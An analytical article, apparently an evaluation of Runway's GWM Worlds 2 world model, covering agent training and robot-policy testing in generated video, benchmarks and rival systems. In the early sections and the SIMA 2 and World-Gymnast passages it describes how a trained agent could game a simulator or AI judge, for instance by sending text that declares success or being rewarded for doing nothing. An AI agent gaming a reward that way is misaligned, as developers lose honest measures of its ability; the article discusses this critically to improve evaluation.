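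A more accurate simulator may not solve the problem, because training an agent searches for whatever scores well, including rare errors in the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) criticises the usual practice of training simulators to reduce one-step prediction error. It proposes training the simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest gap between V(π) and V̂(π). Runway describes no such step for GWM Worlds 2.

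An agent that can write any action as free text could cheat without exploiting a generation error. It could send "the robot arrives at the blue flag", and a model trained to follow text would probably show that. An agent that also controls the surroundings, like the one in the castle, could make the flag slide towards the robot. Runway's test prevents both tricks by limiting the agent to four fixed movements, and anyone training an agent would need a similar restriction.

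Simulator errors can also lower a good agent's score. If the blue flag vanishes just as the robot reaches it, a judge who checks the last frame will record a failure, even though the agent chose every action correctly. When Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies in generated video for *RoboWorld*, objects sometimes fell apart or changed shape once the robot touched them. The researchers therefore replaced the pass-or-fail score with a scale from 0 to 5. An attempt gets 3, for example, if the world model fails at the moment of contact.

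With this scale, their ranking of eight policies came closer to the ranking from real tests, and the rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) rose from 0.922 to 0.970. Their judge used a view from the robot's wrist to spot simulator errors and two fixed views to assess progress. GWM Worlds 2 generates only one view, so a judge could not compare it with another.

### Agents trained in generated video

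Runway already promotes GWM Robotics, the GWM-1 model that predicts the results of a robot's movements, as a source of extra training data and as a faster, safer and more reproducible way to test policies than using physical robots. The announcement doesn't compare predicted success rates with real ones. Runway tested its newer Praxis-1 on a real robot arm, but Praxis-1 controls the robot, so the test doesn't show whether generated video can predict how well another policy performs.

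LingBot-World's developers trained an agent to explore the world model's generated scenes. According to *Advancing Open-source World Models*, the agent takes a single image and outputs ten seconds of key presses, which the world model turns into video. The agent doesn't see the result of one action before choosing the next. The developers report no success rate, and they say the world model has trouble with precise tasks such as picking up a particular cup from a cluttered table.

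Google DeepMind has come closer to what Runway proposes. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays games using a keyboard and mouse. The team let it practise in urban scenes generated by Genie 3, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the team trained the agent further on them. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, which the team had kept out of training.

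But Genie 3 also generated the natural landscapes, and an AI judge again gave the scores. An agent could have shown the same improvement by learning to exploit a common error in Genie 3 or a weakness in the judge.

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, tested their trained policy on real robots. They started with a policy that had learned from human demonstrations and let it practise in a video world model for up to 40 steps per attempt. GPT-4o watched each generated video and gave a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy made eight attempts from the same start, and training weighted attempt k by

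A_k = (r_k − μ) / σ

where r_k is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.46. The successes then get a weight of about +1.6, which makes their actions more likely, and the failures get about −0.5. If one of the successes was a generation error, such as an eggplant jumping into the sink by itself, it gets the same +1.6.

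The researchers then ran the policies on real robots, with ten attempts per task, repeated five times. They compared the result with the original policy and with one that had practised in a conventional physics simulator:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Practice in physics simulator | Practice in generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
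| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

This is the strongest evidence here for training in generated video, because the gains appeared outside the simulator. The physics simulator even contained copies of the test scenes, while the video training didn't include these tasks. But the test covered only four tasks on one type of robot. When Sharma and colleagues gave the policy extra practice from the starting image of the drawer-closing task, its real-world success rate on that task rose to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally fell. They also warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics" and need safety checks before use.

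### Robot policies tested in generated video

Evaluation is a less demanding use than training, because the policy doesn't adapt to the simulator's errors. Researchers often compare predicted and real success rates using the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the two lie on a straight rising line. The predicted rates can be wrong even when r is high. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, and 50%, 60% and 70% in generated video. Then r is exactly 1, but the worst policy's predicted rate is 30 percentage points too high. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that predicted rates don't always match reality but are useful for ranking policies.

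Some studies, including *RoboScape* (2025) and *DreamTrue* (2026), used a physics simulator as the reference, so they measure agreement between two simulators. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Jeon and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) are among the studies that used real robots instead.

| Study | What it compared | Reference | Agreement |
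|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboScape* | Versions of one policy on one task, 100 runs | Physics simulator | r = 0.953 |
| Gemini Robotics Team | One policy under several changes of scene | Real robots | r = 0.86 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Eight policies, 4,186 generated attempts | Real robots | r = 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 sessions each | Real robots | r = 0.983 |
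| *DreamTrue* | Four policies on three tasks, 240 action sequences | Physics simulator | Rank correlation = 0.937 |

Six or eight policies are a small sample, and r tends to be higher when the set includes both very good and very bad ones. The two highest figures also come from different kinds of test. Jeon and colleagues ran a full loop, in which each policy reacted to generated frames for 30 seconds. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received the first image and a policy's complete sequence of actions, so the policy never responded to a generated frame. That test therefore leaves out the errors that an agent and a simulator can cause in each other.

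Predicted success rates can be too low or too high. The Gemini Robotics Team compared eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, using eight-second attempts that people scored. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), which used three policies and three tasks, the tasks were easier in the generated worlds than in reality. This can happen when a model shows failed grasps as successful, as the baseline model in *DreamTrue* did. The paper's improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Someone using GWM Worlds 2 therefore couldn't apply a standard correction and would have to measure its bias first.

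AI judges also make errors. Jeon and colleagues checked about 100 attempts by hand and found that GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than human scores on the six-level scale. GPT-4o sometimes gave full marks when almost nothing in the scene had changed. If a judge overscores every policy by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But if the scores are used in training, they could reward an agent for doing nothing.

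Generated video can also help find dangerous behaviour, which people can then verify. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into starting images and ran a robot policy from those images. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors on the keyboard. The team reproduced these failures with real props. This use doesn't depend on the simulator predicting success rates accurately, but it can miss dangers that the simulator fails to generate.

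### From robot commands to text actions

These robot simulators receive numerical commands, such as the position of the robot's hand, and were trained on videos paired with such commands. Jeon and colleagues specify that their world model never receives text. The instruction "put the banana in the bowl" goes only to the policy, which works out the movements. In GWM Worlds 2, the action itself is text, such as "moves forward". That text specifies no distance or force, so the world model determines how far the robot gets. An agent can therefore learn when to send the text but can't learn how to move a leg.

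The high correlations also come from short tabletop tasks. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, caution that agreement with real outcomes provides assurance only under the conditions tested. A castle with crumbling masonry has no real counterpart in which to count successes, but the flag test could be repeated in a real room with two flags. An evaluator could give a physical robot the same four commands, let the same agent control it, and compare how often it reaches the right flag in each setting. Runway reports no such comparison for GWM Worlds 2.

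## Testing the result and comparing it with other systems

The clips in Runway's announcement show that GWM Worlds 2 can produce such scenes, but not how often it succeeds. Runway chose the clips and does not say how many attempts each one took. The announcement has no benchmark score, user study or latency measurement. Runway wrote the actions for some of the live clips beforehand, which it says gives better quality than playing with keys. The company has published measurements for related models, including the speed of Runway Characters and a preference study for Solaris.

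The announcement also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the model's performance:

- the number of parameters
- the sources and amount of training data
- the type and number of processors that each session needs
- the cost of a minute of generation
- the length of the sliding window
- any content safeguards, such as filters, watermarks or rules about real people's faces and voices

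Hardware and cost determine what the model could be used for. If one session needs eight processors, a film studio might pay for it, but a game with thousands of simultaneous players would be very expensive to run. Safeguards are harder to apply to a live world than to a single clip, because a user can request a new event at any moment, and a filter that checks only the opening prompt would miss that request.

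Some of these facts may be public elsewhere, such as in the Latent Space discussion that gen-ai.news summarised.

### Faults that Runway admits

Runway says that real-time generation "still trades fidelity for speed", but it does not show the same scene generated by both the fast model and the slower one it came from. It also says that very quick camera rotations can degrade details, textures and geometry, but not how fast a rotation has to be to cause this. A quick turn leaves the model little time to build up a new area. If the camera turns at 180 degrees per second and the picture covers 90 degrees, the whole view changes in half a second, or 12 frames.

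Runway also admits that long-term memory is imperfect, but gives no typical time before the model forgets something.

The model accepts only a first frame or a prefilled video as a visual reference. A filmmaker who has pictures of a character from the front, side and back can't supply all three as separate references. A short prefilled video that circles the character would show the model every side, but the model could use those frames only while they remained in its sliding window.

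Runway writes that continued research will solve these problems, and it expects real-time video to improve as offline video did. It gives no dates or targets.

### Six tests for someone with access

Anyone with access to the model could run the tests below to check for these faults and several others. The thresholds are provisional, not an industry standard.

| Test | Procedure | Measure | Repeats | Failure |
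|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast turn | Turn the camera 180° in four seconds, then repeat the turn in one second | Viewers who don't know the speeds pick the clearer picture, taken half a second after each turn | 30 pairs | Viewers prefer the slow turn in 21 or more pairs, or the camera stops over 20° short |
| Changed object | Open a door, look away for 10 or 60 seconds, then return | Share of returns on which the door is as the user left it | 30 for each absence, and as many with the door left shut | The opened door is shut, missing or a different door |
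| Overlapping actions | From second 5 to second 8, one person sits down while another raises an arm | Share of runs in which both perform the right action on time | 30, with the actions swapped in half | An action is missing, late or performed by the wrong person |
| Sound and event | A hammer strikes an anvil once | Time between the frame of contact and the start of the sound | 30 blows | No sound, an extra sound, or a gap of more than three frames (125 ms) |
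| Physical law | Someone drops a cup under Earth's gravity, then under the Moon's | Frames between release and impact | 30 drops under each law | The cup hangs in the air or sinks through the floor, or both falls take equally long |
| Ten-minute session | Run a fixed list of actions for 14,400 frames | Viewers compare picture and sound from the first and last minutes; software counts frames and logs delays | 10 sessions | Colours, faces or voices have changed, frames are missing, or the delay has grown |

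The number of repeats limits what a perfect result can prove. If a model passes all n independent runs, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

p is about 10% for 30 runs, 26% for ten, and 63% for three, the number used in the flag test. An evaluator should fix the prompts in advance, spread the runs over at least six worlds so that the result doesn't depend on one easy scene, and publish every run.

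In the fast-turn test, viewers judge a picture taken after the camera has stopped, because a real camera also blurs during a quick turn. If turning speed made no difference, viewers would prefer the picture from the slow turn in 21 or more of the 30 pairs only about 2% of the time.

The changed-object test needs the runs in which nobody opens the door, because otherwise a model that always drew the door open would get a perfect score. In half of the worlds, the first frame should show the door shut, which may lead the model to draw it shut again after it has been opened. In the other half, the door should first appear later, so that the model has no permanent picture of it. The evaluator should not state whether the door is open in the genesis prompt or later actions. A sharp fall in the success rate between 10 and 60 seconds would also roughly indicate how long the model's useful memory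 lasts.

For the cup, the time t to fall from height h under gravity g is

t = √(2h/g)

A cup dropped from 1.25 metres takes 0.50 seconds (12 frames) to fall on Earth and 1.24 seconds (30 frames) on the Moon. The height of a hand in a generated room is hard to measure, but the drop should take about 2.5 times as long on the Moon from any height. Both tests are needed because a model that has learned how cups fall from ordinary video could pass the Earth test without applying the law in the genesis prompt.

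In the hammer test, the action text should describe the blow but not the noise. Otherwise the model could produce a clang because the text mentioned one, whether or not the hammer had landed.

Using prepared actions at fixed times would make the runs comparable. The evaluator should then repeat some runs using key presses to measure how much quality drops. Recording when each key is pressed and when the first frame changes would give the missing latency figure.

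The silent tests could also run on an open model, such as *Zing-0.5*, for comparison. Its developers estimate that renting a server costs about $0.009 per minute of video, so ten ten-minute sessions would cost about 90 cents.

### What current benchmarks measure

Several research groups have built standard tests for interactive world models. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on picture quality, fidelity to the described setting, response to instructions, consistency and physics. It uses 22 automatic measures and 289 cases, with 1,058 instructions in total. The researchers compared the automatic rankings with the preferences of 400 people for ten aspects of performance and found rank correlations of at least 0.94, though each comparison covered only four to six models.

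An attractive clip doesn't show that a model can be controlled well. Across the 20 models, picture quality correlated strongly with physical plausibility (r = 0.84) but had almost no correlation with accurate navigation (r = −0.12). Navigation scores also fell during a session, dropping 33 points between the first instruction and the fourth and later ones, compared with 13 points for changes to the environment and nine for a subject's actions.

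WBench also checks whether things that the prompt places out of view, such as a river behind the camera, eventually appear. The bridge behind the mage is a similar case. WBench's setting score combines this check with one on whether visible things stay as described. Text-driven video generators averaged 70.9, models steered by camera position averaged 50.5, and Genie 3 scored 61.1. Models trained for navigation may therefore follow descriptions less well, which is a risk for any system meant to do both.

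WBench tested only the nine text-driven models on events, subject actions and changes of perspective. It tested the other 11, including Genie 3, only on navigation, so it has no score for Genie 3 on text-prompted events. GWM Worlds 2 accepts both text and camera input and could in principle be tested on the whole benchmark.

*Zing-0.5* reports selected results from the WBench navigation leaderboard as of 9 September 2026. A bidirectional version of JoyAI-Echo-1.5, apparently a release of the EchoWM model compared below, scored highest of these at 81.6. Zing-0.5 and the four-step version of JoyAI-Echo-1.5 both scored 81.0, but Zing-0.5 did better on physics (73.8 against 70.1) and the JoyAI model on following instructions (87.9 against 84.2). Zing-0.5 generated its test videos at 1248 × 704, more than twice as many pixels as its live output, so its score doesn't reflect exactly what a player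 sees.

WBench cases last 10 to 45 seconds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongWM-Bench*, tested 12 models on 300 tasks of 60 to 180 seconds, with an average of about 41 control steps each. They measured whether the camera turned as instructed and whether a place looked the same when the camera returned. An AI judge scored physical behaviour and whether processes such as melting or flowing continued properly. The table gives some of their results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

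| Model | Camera turns | Match on return | Physical behaviour | Continuing processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HappyOyster | 93.3 | 62.8 | 50.7 | 21.8 |
| Genie 3 | Not scored | Not scored | 67.4 | 21.6 |
| EchoWM | 92.9 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 18.0 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 88.2 | 46.4 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 95.6 | 39.4 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Best of the 12 | 95.9 (Lyra 2.0) | 79.8 (Lyra 2.0) | 67.4 (Genie 3) | 35.7 (DreamX-World) |

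The models' common weakness was continuing processes, on which eight of the 12 scored below 20. A user who floods a room in GWM Worlds 2 depends on this ability, because the water has to keep rising plausibly after it first appears.

Genie 3's lead in physical behaviour is less certain because its hosted version stopped after 60 seconds, while other models had to run for up to three minutes. Wang and colleagues also checked their automatic rankings against human ones for only ten open models, which did not include Genie 3.

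A model can score well on memory if its view barely changes. Cosmos 3 scored 79.3 for matching a place when the camera returned to it but only 23.6 for camera turns, and it had the least motion of the 12 models. Ying and colleagues therefore reduced the consistency score when the view barely changed, which lowered the first LingBot-World's score from 92.7 to 67.1.

Longer tests can also change the ranking. Matrix-Game 3.0 ranked second of 20 on WBench's adjusted test of returning to a view, but ninth of 11 on the equivalent test in *LongWM-Bench*. The two benchmarks use different scenes and measures of similarity, so length may not be the only reason. In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), the ranking of 12 models changed between short clips and sustained interaction. A ten-minute session would be more than three times as long as the longest task in *LongWM-Bench*.

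Return tests that end at the starting point would especially favor GWM Worlds 2, because it keeps its first frame permanently. *ReWorld* (2026) describes a model that can regenerate its starting view after the viewpoint moves away and returns during a 64-second video. An ordinary sliding window would have dropped that view by then. GWM Worlds 2 could do well on such a test and still be unable to reproduce any place it showed later.

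Wang and colleagues compare the view on each return to a place with the first view and, separately, with the view on the previous return. For 10 of the 11 models, the view matched the previous return better than the first view, which suggests that a model tends to repeat its own altered version of a place. Like the WorldTrace test, the comparison with the first view would penalise a model for correctly showing a door that had since been opened.

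In their survey of video world models, Wu and colleagues distinguish coherence within a video from consistency in the underlying world. If a door closes by itself while out of view, the world is inconsistent, but the video can still be coherent because no two neighbouring frames clash. *Zing-0.5* calls for tests in which users change something, leave, and later continue from the result, and acknowledges that its own examples don't establish that the model supports this.

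There is less evidence on generated sound. Wang and colleagues scored the sound of only two systems, EchoWM and HappyOyster. EchoWM was better at matching sounds to visible actions (35.2 against 28.9), while HappyOyster sounded more realistic (48.1 against 44.1). Footsteps roughly followed the walking, but the timing of other sounds was less reliable, and the later parts of some videos contained noise and repeated artificial patterns. The hammer test and the ten-minute session would check GWM Worlds 2 for the same faults.

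*LongWM-Bench* appeared two months after Runway announced GWM Worlds 2 but did not include it. The benchmark includes Genie 3 and HappyOyster, whose weights are private, which shows that outsiders can test a model independently without its weights if they can use it.

### The preference study for Solaris

Runway has measured what people think of Solaris, one of its interactive models. Alaluf and colleagues gave Solaris and Claude Opus 5, a language model that wrote interfaces in code, the same starting images and requests, and recorded the results. They showed 30 pairs of recordings to 250 participants and collected nearly 7,500 judgments.

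| Question | Preferred Solaris | Preferred the coded version | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better follows the instruction? | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Which behaves more naturally in the scene? | 72% | 21% | 7% |

The number of judgments makes the result look more precise than it is, because they all concern the same 30 examples. If participants mostly agreed about each example, the study would be about as informative as 30 independent observations, and the 62% would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. The result also depends on which requests were chosen. One request was to move the camera from a lighthouse balcony down to waves breaking on the rocks, which is an ordinary task for a video model but hard for code that starts from a single picture.

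The figures don't apply to GWM Worlds 2. Solaris is a separate model that responds to clicks and drags, and it was compared with a coded interface, not another world model. The participants watched recordings, so their answers don't cover delay or the experience of playing. They also weren't asked about sound, speech or returning to a place after several minutes.

A study comparing GWM Worlds 2 with a rival world model would give both the same first frames and actions. Participants would play both without knowing which was which and answer separate questions about control, sound and memory.

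### How GWM Worlds 2 compares with current systems

Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known rivals. According to Ball and Spencer, Genie 3 runs at 720p and 24 frames per second, lets users trigger events with text, and stays consistent for "minutes" of interaction. Google opened it to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

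Google DeepMind's Genie 4 appeared on 27 October 2026, less than eight weeks after GWM Worlds 2. According to the company's *Genie 4* page, users can create worlds from text and images, then explore and shape them in real time. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it is Google's first real-time world model with its own audio, and that only selected testers can use it. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can drift.

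EchoWM is the open model closest to GWM Worlds 2 in its range of sound. *EchoWM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates 720p video with speech, music and environmental sound while the user moves through the scene. Its live control is limited to navigation and the viewpoint, so users can't direct characters, which GWM Worlds 2 allows.

The next table lists published specifications, not test results. A dash marks an unconfirmed figure.

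| System | Resolution | Frames per second | Audio | Controls | Session length | Memory | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWM Worlds 2 | 720p | 24 | Speech, effects and ambient sound | Timed text for subjects or the scene; camera input for each frame | No preset limit | First frame, genesis prompt and recent frames | Research preview with a contact form |
| Genie 4 | — | — | Yes | Text and image prompts; live interaction | — | Details can drift | Selected testers |
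| Genie 3 | 720p | 24 | None | Keys and text events | 60 seconds in the hosted version | Consistent for "minutes" | US AI Ultra subscribers from January 2026 |
| HappyOyster | — | — | Environmental sound and music | Keys; live editing of characters, camera and scene | — | — | Hosted, with private weights |
| EchoWM | 720p | — | Speech, music and environmental sound | Keys or a continuous camera path | Continues over several turns | Early and recent frames, plus a compact record of the past | Open weights |
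| Zing-0.5 | 832 × 480 | 24 | None reported | Keys with adjustable strength; live text | No limit stated | Opening frame, recent frames and one frame kept after a new prompt | Open weights |
| LingBot-World v2 | — | — | None reported | Movement and text events | — | — | Open weights |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | — | — | None reported | Keys | — | Stored views matched to the camera | Open weights |

The published speed and resolution of the first LingBot-World may not apply to its second version. Matrix-Game also has a newer version, 3.5, which Zhang and colleagues list as accepting continuous camera paths.

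Going by these specifications, GWM Worlds 2 is unusual in combining generated speech, text actions for individual subjects and separate camera control at 720p. HappyOyster also lets users alter a world while it runs, but it has separate modes for exploring and directing, while GWM Worlds 2 lets users do both at once. Genie 4 may offer much the same features, and how much of Runway's advantage remains will depend on Genie 4's exact controls.

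Published specifications can differ from what users get. Google describes Genie 3 as consistent for minutes, but the hosted version has a 60-second limit, which may reflect cost as well as quality. "No preset limit" for GWM Worlds 2 means only that the model can keep generating frames, and nobody outside Runway has published a test of what those frames look like after ten minutes.

The frame rates in the table don't measure response time either. Zing-0.5's developers measured 24.63 frames per second with one RTX 5090 graphics processor for each user, just above the 24 it needs. But the model generates frames in blocks of 16, so a user who presses a key may wait up to two-thirds of a second for the next block. Runway's frame-by-frame generation should shorten this wait, but only a latency measurement could confirm it.
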